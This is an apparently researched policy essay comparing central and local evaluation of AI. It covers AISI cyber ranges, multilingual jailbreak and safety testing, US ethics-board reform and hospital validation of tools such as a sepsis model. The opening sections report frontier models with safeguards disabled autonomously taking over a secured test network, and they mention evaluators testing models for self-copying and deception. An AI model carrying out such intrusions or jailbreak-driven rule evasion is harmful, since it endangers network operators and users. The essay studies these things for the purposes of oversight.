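At the median price, the twelve runs cost about $2,000. Building the range was the expensive part, since it took experts five months, as Faisal reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026). In Kaplow's terms, a central test costs a lot to write but little to apply to each case. Running AISI's ranges on other models can cost even less. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives about $85 for one long run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

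Evaluators have to write a new test whenever models outgrow the old one. AISI expected Zero Energy to stay unsolved for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it. The range can still show when a cheaper model catches up, but it can no longer rank the leading models by whether they succeed, only by how long they take and how much they cost.

Few organisations can do this work well. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up AISI, told CEPA that the institute's success came from early political will, freedom to operate, funding and top talent. Government institutes also hold national security information that AI companies lack. A private evaluator without it may not know which dangerous abilities to look for, and a company has to trust any outsider it gives access to an unreleased model. Even AISI doesn't cover every risk. METR, a research institute in Berkeley, specialises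 in testing whether models can copy themselves, and Apollo Research in London specialises in deception. AISI also has no power to impose its conclusions on companies.

A second evaluator is useful because different tests can give quite different impressions of the same model. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on challenges using real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard and none of the "elite". It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that human judgements of difficulty are a poor guide to where a model will fail.

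### What a real company can conclude

A company reading AISI's report will want to know whether these models could break into its own network, and the test conditions matter more than the score in judging that.

| Condition in the test | What it means for a real company |
|---|---|
| AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards | The success rates don't apply to public versions with working safeguards |
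| Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to incidents | A company with an alert security team might stop an attack that succeeded here |
| A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended | The result is weak evidence about getting in from outside |
| One built-in protection was off, and the machines lacked the latest security updates | An up-to-date network may be harder to attack |
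| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment | Most companies have all three, and so have different weaknesses |

Most of these conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. The last could have made it easier or harder, because AISI had secured its network carefully and many companies haven't.

Even so, a company can no longer assume that a carefully configured but unmonitored network will withstand an attack by a model of this class. It should also assume that an attacker who has such a model without safeguards may need only a few hundred dollars of computing for each attempt. The NCSC responded with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which tells all organisations that frontier AI changes their calculation of risk.

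But AISI's result doesn't show how likely a particular company is to suffer a successful attack. That depends on who watches the network at night, how quickly the company installs updates, and which old machines it still runs. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, who could steer them past obstacles.

Central tests are much better at showing that a model can do something dangerous than at showing that it is safe. Once GPT-6.2 Astra has taken over one well-secured network, operators of other networks know it has that ability, even if their own networks are different. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because a bigger budget or better supporting software might have changed the outcome, as it did in Booz Allen's ranking.

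The British government has added its own local tests. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a case study by the science and technology ministry and the cyber agency, warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real use. It describes weekly sessions in which staff used frontier models to search the government's public code for unknown flaws. AISI had experience of testing models on simulated networks, but it had to examine its own system to find the mistakes there. It spent two weeks using models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its research platform, and it found and fixed several.

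### The same test in ten languages

A central test can cover more local differences if people from many places help to write and score it. The network behind the NAAIMES guide has tried this. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members are the European Union and nine countries, including Kenya, Japan and the United States. In the network's first joint exercise, the institutes gave the model Llama 3.1 405B standard tests of mathematics, reading and general knowledge. According to Korea AISI, the exercise showed that multilingual testing was possible but that the institutes needed to align their methods.

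The second exercise dealt with safety. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) started from 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). The institutes translated these into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts, though some languages received only part of the set. Singapore's institute ran them on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and had a third model judge the answers. People at the institutes then judged the answers too, and their judgement prevailed where they disagreed with the model.

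On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models tended to do slightly worse in other languages than in English, but stayed within roughly 10–15% of their English results. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. However, both models protected privacy less well in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other, a gap that testers would miss if they treated English results as the upper limit on safety.

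The AI judge's reliability also varied by language:

| Language | Answers on which the AI judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Most often, the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one example, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this answer as factual and suitably cautious, but the human assessors thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

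In Japanese, this disagreement was larger than the differences between languages that the institutes were trying to measure. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but a judge that is usually too lenient will make a model look safer than it is.

Evaluators can correct for a judge's leniency by having people re-read a sample of the answers. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of 700 Japanese answers, and people re-read a random 100 of the 700. If the judge accepted 92 of those 100 and people accept only 80, the judge is about 12 percentage points too lenient, so a better estimate for the whole set is 78%. The sample has to be Japanese, because a correction based on English answers, where the judge and people rarely disagreed, would have changed little.

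Translating a prompt also couldn't settle what the right answer was, because people who speak the same language can live under different laws and so need different tests. One prompt, about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, was supposed to test whether a model would help someone violate copyright. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, judged the answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright had expired at the start of 2016. The request was lawful there, so the prompt no longer tested whether a model would help with a violation.

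Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. The results come from one run per language, most languages had few human assessors, and assessors sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

The third and latest round came out in July 2025, before the paper on the second. It tested AI agents, which can plan and use tools, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber-security, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). AISI reports that the agents behaved safely in only about 40% of English tests. In the best language, the rate was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. Some combinations of model and risk had reached about 99% in the earlier exercise. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed, but it does not support assuming that a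 model that answers questions safely will also act safely.

### Whether a test measures what matters

The *Waste Land* prompt lacked what researchers call construct validity, meaning that it did not measure the concept it was supposed to measure. External validity is whether a test's results hold under real conditions. A test can have one kind of validity without the other. In the referral example, the national agency's test had a problem with external validity because its letters were unlike the bilingual hospital's. It would have had a problem with construct validity if counting omissions were a poor measure of a summary's safety, perhaps because a summary's emphasis misleads specialists more often than its omissions do. Adding more second-language letters would fix only the problem with external validity.

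Relins and Birks think construct validity is the main obstacle to applying findings about general-purpose models in one use to another. A face-matching tool either names the right person or doesn't, but a good summary of a police report has to be factually sound, complete, fairly framed and relevant to the decision. How much each quality matters depends on the task and the reader. If two police forces define a good summary differently, one force's score is of little use to the other.

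Relins and Birks find the same problem even in programming, where measurement should be easiest because programmers can check code automatically by running it against a set of tests. They cite a 2025 study by Rein in which code that passed such tests was still frequently unfit for use.

Bias is also harder to detect in open-ended output. In a tool that gives a yes or no, it shows up as different error rates for different groups. A language model might instead describe one ethnic group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed", and a reviewer would have to compare many reports to notice. Central testers can partly address this by giving a model pairs of reports that are identical except for the person's ethnicity, and comparing the wording of its output. Relins and Birks cite research in which models passed direct tests for bias but still linked race with crime in indirect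 ones. They take this as a reason to doubt the standard tests. It also shows that researchers can find hidden bias without visiting police stations, if they use suitable tests.

Relins and Birks also argue that a finding applies only to the version of the model tested. If a developer changes the training, the patterns of bias can change in ways that nobody could have predicted from the old version, and there is no established basis for deciding how often to test again. Central testing answers this objection better than their others, because an automated test is easy to repeat and everyone can use the new result. The tester does have to know that the model has changed, however, and NAAIMES notes that a company serving a model can alter its behaviour through the company's own settings. A central body would therefore do well to re-run a fixed set of tasks at regular intervals without waiting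 for an announcement.

Relins and Birks conclude that each deployment must generate its own evidence, but this goes too far for some questions. If a model invented details in 5% of incident summaries at each of ten police forces, the eleventh should take that into account. Researchers can measure how well a finding from one deployment applies to others.

Suppose central testers try one version of a model on 1,000 incident reports in each of five forces and count the summaries with an important omission. If the counts are 24, 27, 30, 32 and 37, the differences are no larger than chance would produce, and a sixth force can reasonably expect about 30 such summaries per 1,000 reports. If the counts are 12, 25, 30, 33 and 50, the average is still 30, but the highest and lowest differ by 38, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 20. Some difference between the forces is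 affecting the results, so the sixth force needs its own test.

### Would one national body solve the problem?

The independent national body that Relins and Birks propose for policing would have four features:

- enough technical experts in one place to design sound evaluations, which individual forces cannot manage
- independence from suppliers, from the police and from a government that has promised savings from AI
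- power to decide which uses may go ahead and on what conditions, to require a new evaluation when a model changes, and to suspend a use when the evidence no longer supports it
- openness about its methods, findings and reasoning, so that outsiders can check its work.

Relins and Birks acknowledge that no country has such a body. They see national AI institutes as proof that governments can gather the expertise, and the United Kingdom's new Police.AI unit as a sign that ministers accept the need for national capacity.

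The proposal is hard to reconcile with the rest of Relins and Birks's argument. If findings carry over poorly because uses differ, bringing the experts together doesn't make the uses more alike. Relins and Birks would reply that the body's task is to study particular police uses in working conditions. They expect those studies to support general conclusions eventually, so they must believe that findings about one police task can carry over from force to force, even if not from policing to hospitals. That is plausible, since forces in one country share laws, forms and training, but they offer no evidence for it. The five-force comparison would be a sensible first project for the new body.

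Pooling solves several of the problems they describe. It gives the public an examiner with no commercial stake in the results, and it means forty forces don't each have to invent a way to judge summaries. It could also settle what counts as a good summary for a given decision. That is partly a policy question, and someone has to answer it before any test makes sense.

Local facts are harder to pool. Suppose the comparison shows that forces differ, so somebody must read 200 summaries in each of 40 forces each time the model changes, which happens four times a year. At ten minutes each, those 32,000 summaries would take about 5,300 hours a year, or the work of three or four full-time staff. A national body could afford that for one important use, but fifty uses would take nearly 170 staff.

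A mistake by a single authority can also affect every force. When forty forces choose separately, a bad choice harms the people in one area. If the national body wrongly approves a tool, every force may adopt it, and if it wrongly suspends one, forces where the tool works well lose it too. Publishing the evidence helps outsiders find errors in the body's reasoning, but it doesn't help them notice that a supervisor in one station has started deciding from the summary alone. The body can learn that only from somebody in the station, who may have their own reasons for keeping the tool.

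## One central decision informed by local facts: research ethics boards

American medical research has long depended on local informants of this kind. Before doctors can test a new treatment on patients, an ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must approve the study's written plan, or protocol. The board can also require changes or refuse approval. A trial at thirty hospitals could once need approval from thirty boards, each reviewing the same protocol. Federal policy has since moved most government-funded studies to a single board, which decides for every site but must consider each site's local context. This is the "central decision on local facts" from the earlier table, and the boards' experience is the closest thing to a long-term test of it.

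### Why one board replaced many

Separate boards could reach very different verdicts on the same study. In 2006, the family doctor Lee Green and three colleagues described the review of an observational study at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One site exempted the study from review, and another rejected it as too risky. Getting through the boards took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months, or 109 hours per clinic. The clinics all belonged to one federal health system and the study tested no treatment, so local differences are unlikely to explain such different verdicts.

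In *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan to speed up clinical research, the US health department (HHS) argues against duplicate review. It says that when dozens of sites review the same document, their timelines diverge and paperwork builds up without a matching benefit to participants. The plan gives no evidence for this lack of benefit, and in principle each additional board is another chance to notice a mistake.

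Whether those chances help patients depends on what a board does when it finds a fault. Suppose a protocol has a fault that endangers patients at all twelve hospitals, and each local board has a 30% chance of noticing it. If the boards judge independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one of them notices. But if each board corrects the fault only at its own hospital, an average of 30% of the hospitals get the correction. A single board with a 60% chance of noticing would do twice as well on average, although it would protect either every hospital or none. The local boards would do much better than the single board if they told each other what they found. If each board read less carefully because eleven others were reading the same protocol, the average share of hospitals that corrected the fault on their own would fall below 30%.

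The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, announced its single-board policy in 2016 and applied it from January 2018. A similar requirement took effect in 2020 under the Common Rule, the research ethics regulation that federal departments share. Under that regulation, set out in eCFR's *Cooperative Research*, US institutions in a joint study must rely on one board's approval, but each remains responsible for safeguarding participants. Hurley's *FDA Proposes New Rule on Cooperative Research to Harmonize with Common Rule* lists two exceptions, one for studies where a law, including tribal law, requires more than one board, and one for studies where the department behind the research decides that a single board is inappropriate.

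Many drug trials get no federal money, and for these the change is still pending. They come under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose regulation allows but does not require institutions to rely on another board. This was still the rule in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Cooperative research*, a copy of the regulations. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed making a single board compulsory. According to WCG, a company that runs ethics boards, the agency expected to issue the final rule in December 2024. But in June 2026 HHS wrote that the FDA was still "considering rulemaking", and in July the law firm Ropes & Gray still called it a "potential rulemaking" in *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026). The formal process can take more than a year, according to BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026).

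### One study, step by step

The best description of the system at work comes from the Trial Innovation Network, a federally funded group whose three ethics boards (at Johns Hopkins, Utah and Vanderbilt) act as single boards for other institutions. By 2022 they had supported more than 70 studies through more than 800 arrangements with individual sites, or about eleven sites per study. Johnson, Singleton and colleagues (2022), in *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review*, set out the network's procedure. An invented trial of a new way to control pain after knee surgery, at twelve hospitals, would go through it like this:

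1. The lead research team consults one of the boards, and each hospital signs a reliance agreement. This is a contract in which the hospital accepts the board's decision and the two sides divide up the remaining duties, such as who reviews patient privacy.
2. Each hospital reports its local context through an online system. A profile, which the hospital completes once and keeps up to date, covers local laws, policies, compulsory consent wording and the population it serves. For each study, the hospital's research-protection staff add conflicts of interest, standards of care, staff training and the results of other safety reviews. The local investigator, the doctor in charge of the study there, explains any differences in how the hospital will recruit patients or obtain consent.
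3. The central board reviews the main protocol together with the lead hospital, and then considers each further hospital's application.
4. Each hospital completes its own checks. For example, its pharmacy has to be able to handle the drug, and someone has to work out who pays for which procedures.
5. The central board approves the hospital as a site, and the hospital gives its own permission to start.

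Reliance agreements would be a serious obstacle if every pair of institutions had to negotiate one, so NIH funded a standard agreement called SMART IRB. More than 1,080 organisations had signed it by March 2023, according to *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023). Signatories still decide study by study whether to rely on another board.

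A hospital's duties continue after the trial starts. If a local investigator breaks the rules, the central board can act on the study but has no authority over the investigator. The hospital, as the employer, has to deal with that person, possibly relying on the board's findings without having all the information behind them.

### What the local form leaves out

The network's boards found local context harder to collect than they expected. People usually took "local context" to mean a community's social, cultural and political attitudes. Johnson and colleagues report that differences in hospitals' policies and ordinary practice may matter more to the board's decision. Several of the network's studies compared a new treatment with "usual care", which often differed between hospitals.

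In the knee trial, suppose 4% of patients have a serious complication with the new method. At one hospital the rate under usual care is 6%, so the new method lowers a patient's risk. Another hospital already uses a better technique with a rate of 3%, so the new method raises the risk there. The board has to weigh risks and benefits separately for the two hospitals, and a consent form that is accurate at the first would mislead patients at the second. But the protocol specifies only "usual care", and a hospital could truthfully answer every question about its laws, policies and population without mentioning its technique.

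Protocols generally did not describe such differences. Johnson and colleagues say the boards often learned of them "haphazardly", in conversations with hospital staff. In response, the network revised its standard forms and added study-specific questions. It also advises researchers to work out in advance which differences in care, law or policy could matter and to provide for them in the protocol. Otherwise, the board has to reconsider each time a new hospital turns out to have differences nobody expected.

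Central boards missed much of the local detail because nobody had asked the right question, rather than because the hospital wanted a different decision from the agency, as in the earlier model of reporting to a central decider. An honest hospital can cause this problem as easily as a self-interested one. Green and colleagues describe boards forgetting to request information they need and sites forgetting to supply it. A board might then approve research that breaks a state's law, or accept a procedure as standard care at a hospital where it is unusual.

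Experts also disagree about what the forms are for. In *Local context review by single institutional review boards*, Morain, Bollinger and colleagues (2024) ran a three-round Delphi study with 21 specialists between October 2023 and May 2024. Participants in a Delphi study see the group's answers before they answer again. Of the 20 who completed the second round, 18 agreed that local context review should protect the rights and welfare of local participants, and 15 agreed that it should ensure compliance with laws and policies. When asked which goal mattered most, 10 chose compliance and 9 chose protection. Most thought reviewers should consider all four kinds of local fact in this table, but they were much less confident in how the system handles some of them.

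| Kind of local fact | Experts who thought current processes allow adequate consideration of it |
|---|---|
| State and local laws | 16 of 20 |
| The institution | 14 of 20 |
| The investigator and research team | 12 of 20 |
| The population and participants | 9 of 20 |

A hospital's lawyer can list the relevant laws once and reuse the list, but facts about patients are harder to report. The experts said that nobody had settled which facts to collect, that boards had no standard tools for finding them and too few staff to review them, and that it was unclear who should do the reviewing. The process therefore seems weakest at handling the facts that most directly concern the people it is meant to protect. This evidence is the opinion of a small, chosen panel, though, and the study did not examine any board's decisions.

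### Has it saved time?

The most direct comparison of single and local review is NIH's, from one influenza vaccine trial. DIA Global Forum's *The FDA sIRB Power Shift and Its Impact on Clinical Research Efficiency* reports that approval took an average of 81 days with a single board and 121 days with local boards, and that the first patient joined after 126 days instead of 149. (Its author works for Advarra, a company that sells ethics review.) The single board therefore saved 40 days on approval but only 23 days by the time the first patient joined, probably because it did not speed up contracts, staffing and other local preparations.

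The network's figures also suggest that most of the time goes on local work. In 2018 the median site applied 147 days after being invited to rely on the central board. By 2021 this had fallen to 95 days. Once a site applied, approval took an average of 12 to 14 days, so even in 2021 sites spent roughly seven times as long preparing to apply as waiting for a decision. (The central board also has to review the main protocol, which took a median of 56 to 77.5 days, depending on the year.) The drop in preparation time suggests that people learned the procedure, and the network saw lead teams manage better once they had been through it before. Without a comparison group, though, the figures can't show whether local boards would have been faster.

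Many of the expected gains had not appeared elsewhere by March 2022, when SMART IRB held a half-day workshop on what was going wrong. It included 63 invited participants from 47 institutions, funders, regulators and other bodies, plus 14 SMART IRB staff. According to Green and colleagues, most hospitals that relied on an outside board still required an internal application. Some checked only what they had to, but others repeated almost the whole ethics review, which cancelled any saving. The organisers did not count how many hospitals did this, but they promote single boards, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problems.

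The regulation took the decision away from hospitals but left them responsible for their participants. Cautious hospitals understandably wanted to know what they were responsible for, so they kept duplicating much of the work. A hospital may also use one computer system for ethics applications and for its radiation, pharmacy and conflict-of-interest checks, so researchers have to fill in the whole application to reach the parts that are still needed.

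Each study has its own single board, so a hospital that takes part in twenty studies may deal with twenty boards. Each board has its own forms, deadlines and definition of serious rule-breaking, and Green and colleagues report that the same event can have widely different consequences depending on the board. Some of the old inconsistency between hospitals has therefore reappeared between central boards. A SMART IRB committee has recommended common procedures, but institutions have been slow to adopt them.

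For simple studies, a single board may not be worth the effort. Most institutions approve low-risk research in under two weeks, and workshop participants said that arranging a single board often took more work than asking each local one. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the requirement might start at, say, five sites instead of two. If a single board takes 60 hours per study plus 10 hours per site to set up, and local review takes 25 hours per site, the two take the same time at four sites. At two sites the single board takes 80 hours instead of 50, and at twelve it takes 180 instead of 300. These numbers are invented because, as Johnson and colleagues point out, nobody has properly documented the real costs.

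### Has it protected people as well?

The speed of a decision doesn't show how good it is. Johnson and colleagues warned in 2022 against judging the reform by speed and called for measures of how well it protects participants. In December 2024 Morain and colleagues still described its effect on protection as "less clear" than its effect on speed, and they could not say whether single boards identify and deal with local problems. In its 2026 plan to extend single boards to more trials, HHS cites delay and duplication but gives no measurement of protection. There is still no good evidence on the reform's main risk, although it has been in force for more than eight years.

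Researchers could test without much difficulty whether single boards find local problems as well as local boards do. They could take old applications from forty sites and plant a local problem in twenty of them, such as a state law that conflicts with the consent form or a hospital whose usual care is better than the protocol assumes. They could then give the same applications to both kinds of board and compare how many problems each finds. The test would have to cover the collection of local facts as well as the board meeting, because a board can't find a problem if the form leaves out the relevant facts.

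Without such a test, the argument about protection rests on particular kinds of study. Emergency research is one of the hardest cases. Patients who arrive unconscious can't agree to take part, so US rules allow some trials without their consent if researchers first consult the surrounding community. Green and colleagues doubt that one board can do this well in many distant places at once. Yet only 7 of the 20 experts in the Delphi study thought such trials should be exempt from the single-board rule, and 8 supported an exemption for studies of unique ethnic or religious groups. Of the thirteen kinds of study they considered, a majority supported exempting only non-clinical research in which the sites do different work. The experts did agree that some exemptions should exist, and 11 of the 18 who remained in the last round wanted them decided case by case.

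### Who chooses the board

Under the FDA's proposal, the sponsor (usually the company that pays for the trial) would have to use a single board. WCG explains that a hospital would then have to accept the sponsor's choice of board or stay out of the study. A local board that knows its patients well could no longer insist on a change.

Some critics of local boards want researchers to have more choice of board. IFP, an American think tank, found cases in which ethics review delayed important research by more than a year, and one that took two and a half years. It blames bureaucratic inertia rather than real ethical concerns, though its cases don't show how common such delays are. Universities often steer researchers to their own board, so that board can be slow without losing applications. An outside board that researchers can leave has a clear reason to be quicker.

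A board that earns fees from sponsors also has a reason to be lenient, because it may lose business if it refuses their studies or demands expensive changes. This risk is greater under a single board, because the sponsor needs only one approval and no other board can disagree. The remedy is to stop the company under review from choosing its reviewer. The Common Rule partly does this by having the federal department that supports or conducts the study identify the board.

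### What carries over to AI

AI oversight could use the same basic division of work. A central body would evaluate the model once and then ask each hospital about its own circumstances.

The knee trial suggests that the questions should be specific. A general request to "describe your local context" would probably get a paragraph about the hospital's size and region. For referral summaries, it would work better to use the earlier questions about who relies on the output and whether they also see the original, and to ask what languages the letters are in. The developer could draft the list, since it should know which conditions its tests covered, but people who have used the tool should add to it. Facts that don't change from tool to tool should go on one form shared by all tools. Otherwise a hospital with forty AI tools could end up repeating itself to many reviewers, like a hospital with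 twenty trials.

The division of responsibility also has to be explicit. If the central body approves a tool but the hospital remains liable for every harm, a careful hospital will repeat the central evaluation, as many did with ethics review. A better agreement would make the central body responsible for its evaluation of the model, and the hospital responsible for reporting accurately and using the tool as it reported. Hospitals would still need money and staff to do their part. New research sites such as private practices struggled with their local duties even with the network's help, and small clinics that buy AI tools may well do the same.

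The largest difference from AI oversight is that a study follows a written protocol. Researchers can amend the protocol, but they normally have to write the amendment down and get it approved before they act on it, so the board knows what it is approving. An AI model and its uses can change without any such step. Johnson and colleagues found that, even with written protocols, boards had limited ability to collect local information after a study began, a weakness that would matter more for AI.

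AI oversight could also involve many more sites. The network made about 800 arrangements in its first five years, or about 160 a year. If 600 hospitals used one AI tool and each reported one important change a year, that tool alone would produce almost four times as many reports. Experts could not read them all, so the body would need a sorting rule. It might automatically accept a report from a hospital whose letters are all in a language that the central test covered and whose nurses read every original, but send the bilingual hospital's report to a reviewer.

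Trials have safeguards that most AI tools lack. Participants read a consent form and can decline, whereas a patient whose referral letter goes through a model may never know. Researchers also track what happens to participants, so a bad decision by the board may show up in the results. A hospital that uses AI summaries doesn't track outcomes this way unless somebody sets it up, so the central body would have no patient outcomes showing that the hospital's form was wrong or out of date.

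## Local checks under a national standard: AI in hospitals

The main argument for letting each hospital decide under a national standard is that hospitals have records of which patients got worse, and a central body doesn't. American hospitals largely work this way. The FDA clears AI products that count as medical devices. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, cite a count of 691 cleared products by late 2023, most of them for radiology. But clearance doesn't show how a product will perform at each hospital that buys it, and some hospital AI doesn't count as a medical device.

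### A sepsis alarm at the University of Michigan

The best-known local check of a hospital AI tool examined a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly with antibiotics. Epic, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals the model, which scores each inpatient's risk from the data in their record. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, compared these scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%).

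| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Score high enough for an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it flagged, was therefore 33%. Its specificity, the share of other stays it correctly left unflagged, was 83%. Staff would have had to look into about eight alerts to find one case of sepsis, and they had already caught many of the cases the model flagged. The model flagged only 183 stays in which a patient with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time.

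Researchers often summarize the performance of such a model with one number, the AUC. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

Those figures are for a version of the model that is now years old. After the criticism, Epic announced that it would tune the model to each hospital's mix of patients, as Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) recount in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond One-Time Validation* that studies at other hospitals got quite different results, partly because they used different methods. They add that when COVID-19 changed who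 was in hospital, at least one large academic hospital had to switch the model off, and alerts per patient rose substantially across a sample of 24 hospitals.

At least two studies also found that the model's predictions came too late to be useful. The model seems to have used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. A model built this way can do well in a test without giving the doctor any new information. A hospital that only counted correct alerts would miss this problem, so it also has to check how many of them came before the doctor acted.

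### Why results change from one hospital to another

Differences in patients alone can greatly change how often a model's alerts are correct. Suppose two hospitals use a model with the sensitivity and specificity that Wong and colleagues measured. About one alert in eight would be correct at a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis, compared with about one in 26 at a hospital where 2% have it. The model is equally good at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at both hospitals, but nurses at the second will probably soon stop answering its alerts.

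Equipment matters because a model trained on one maker's scanner may treat another's images differently. Coding matters because it determines what counts as a correct answer. If one hospital records sepsis whenever a doctor suspects it and another waits for laboratory results, the same alert can count as correct at the first and as a false alarm at the second. Workflow affects how recent the model's data is, since some wards take blood samples every few hours and others once a day. Hospitals using the same model may also set different alert thresholds, which can lead to different rates of missed cases.

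Youssef and colleagues think nobody should expect a model that relies on such operational data to work everywhere. If a model predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they would want to know how.

Scans depend less on a hospital's routines, so one would expect radiology models to transfer better to new hospitals, and several do. Suleman and colleagues searched for studies from 2022 to mid-2025 that had tested a diagnostic model both where its developers built it and somewhere else. Only six met their criteria, and the table shows four of them.

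| Task | Original setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Finding prostate cancer on MRI | Sensitivity 96%, specificity 68% | Sensitivity 95%, specificity 67% |
| Telling COVID-19 from influenza and normal lungs on CT | Sensitivity 88%, specificity 87% | Sensitivity 83%, specificity 91% |
| Classifying bone metastases on CT | Accuracy 92% | Accuracy 91% |
| Finding neck fractures on CT | Sensitivity 85%, specificity 94% | Sensitivity 86%, specificity 70% |

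The median fall in AUC was only about 0.03. The exception was the neck-fracture model, which found as many fractures as before but would raise 300 false alarms per 1,000 patients without a fracture, up from 60. The new patients were older, which may explain the change, but this was also the smallest study and the only one that Suleman and colleagues rated at high risk of bias. They conclude that performance was consistently lower in new settings, but their figures are more mixed, since specificity rose in the lung study.

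Developers can prevent some of these losses centrally. One team added synthetic lesions to the training images for a model that detects multiple sclerosis. The model's AUC on outside data was 0.933, compared with 0.836 without the added lesions. Models trained on scans from several hospitals also tended to lose less performance.

Six studies are too few to show how often a model fails badly. Suleman and colleagues cite an older review of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC. A hospital buying a radiology tool should therefore expect it to perform slightly worse on local data and check that the drop isn't large.

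### Testing before use and then again

Before a prediction model goes on sale, its developers usually test it on data from one or a few outside hospitals, which is called external validation. Youssef and colleagues object that this has become the final test. Researchers often choose the outside data because they are available, and those hospitals may be very different from the next one that buys the model. Youssef and colleagues want every hospital to do recurring local validation, which means testing a model on its own patients before using it and repeating the test for as long as the model stays in use.

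Their proposal is two pages long and says little about when a hospital should act on a result. Hellmeier and colleagues, some of whom work for a medical device company, supply more of the detail. Put together, the procedure for a sepsis model would run roughly like this:

1. **Past records.** The hospital runs the model on earlier patients and compares its scores with their confirmed diagnoses. This affects nobody's care, and the hospital gets an early warning if its patients differ from the ones the developer used.
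2. **Thresholds.** The hospital decides what performance it requires and which score should trigger an alert.
3. **Silent trial.** The model scores current patients, but staff don't see the results. The hospital can then find out whether live data reach the model complete and in time, which old records can't show.
4. **Tuning.** If the results are too poor, the manufacturer retrains the model on local data, and the hospital tests it on patients whose data the manufacturer did not use for this.
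5. **Monitoring and retesting.** Once staff are using the alerts, the hospital tests again on a fixed schedule, after events such as a safety incident or a new clinical procedure, and whenever continuous monitoring shows a marked change in the model's inputs or outputs. The schedule can start out frequent and relax if little changes.

The second step involves a choice that no national body could make well from a distance. Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients a year and 400 of them have sepsis. Its test on past records might give these invented results:

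| Alert threshold | Sepsis cases flagged | False alarms | Alerts per day | Alerts per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 2,400 | 7.4 | 9 |
| Medium | 240 | 960 | 3.3 | 5 |
| High | 140 | 280 | 1.2 | 3 |

A hospital with a nurse on every shift whose only job is responding to emergencies might choose the low threshold. A hospital without one might find that its staff ignore seven alerts a day but answer three. A national standard can still limit the choice, for instance by requiring a model to flag at least half of all cases with no more than six alerts per real case. Only the medium threshold would pass here, but at another hospital a different one might pass, or none. If none passes, moving the threshold won't help, because it only exchanges missed cases for false alarms. The model would then need to be tuned or replaced.

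Hospitals can't do the tuning alone. Hellmeier and colleagues point out that a hospital can stop using a poor device, but only the manufacturer has the technical access to retrain it. They think American and European rules will allow some tuning without a new certification, though they want regulators to say more clearly how much they allow.

Tuning also weakens central oversight. If 300 hospitals each have their own tuned version, the national body has cleared a model that none of them is running. A fault that one hospital finds may be absent from another hospital's version or appear there in a different form. The manufacturer could limit this problem by running every tuned version on the same test cases and reporting the results to the regulator.

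Monitoring is difficult because a useful alert changes the outcome. If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient gets antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the hospital's statistics will then show a false alarm. The silent trial avoids this problem, so its results are the best baseline a hospital will get. Once staff can see the alerts, the number of sepsis cases without any alert is a more dependable warning sign than the number of false alarms.

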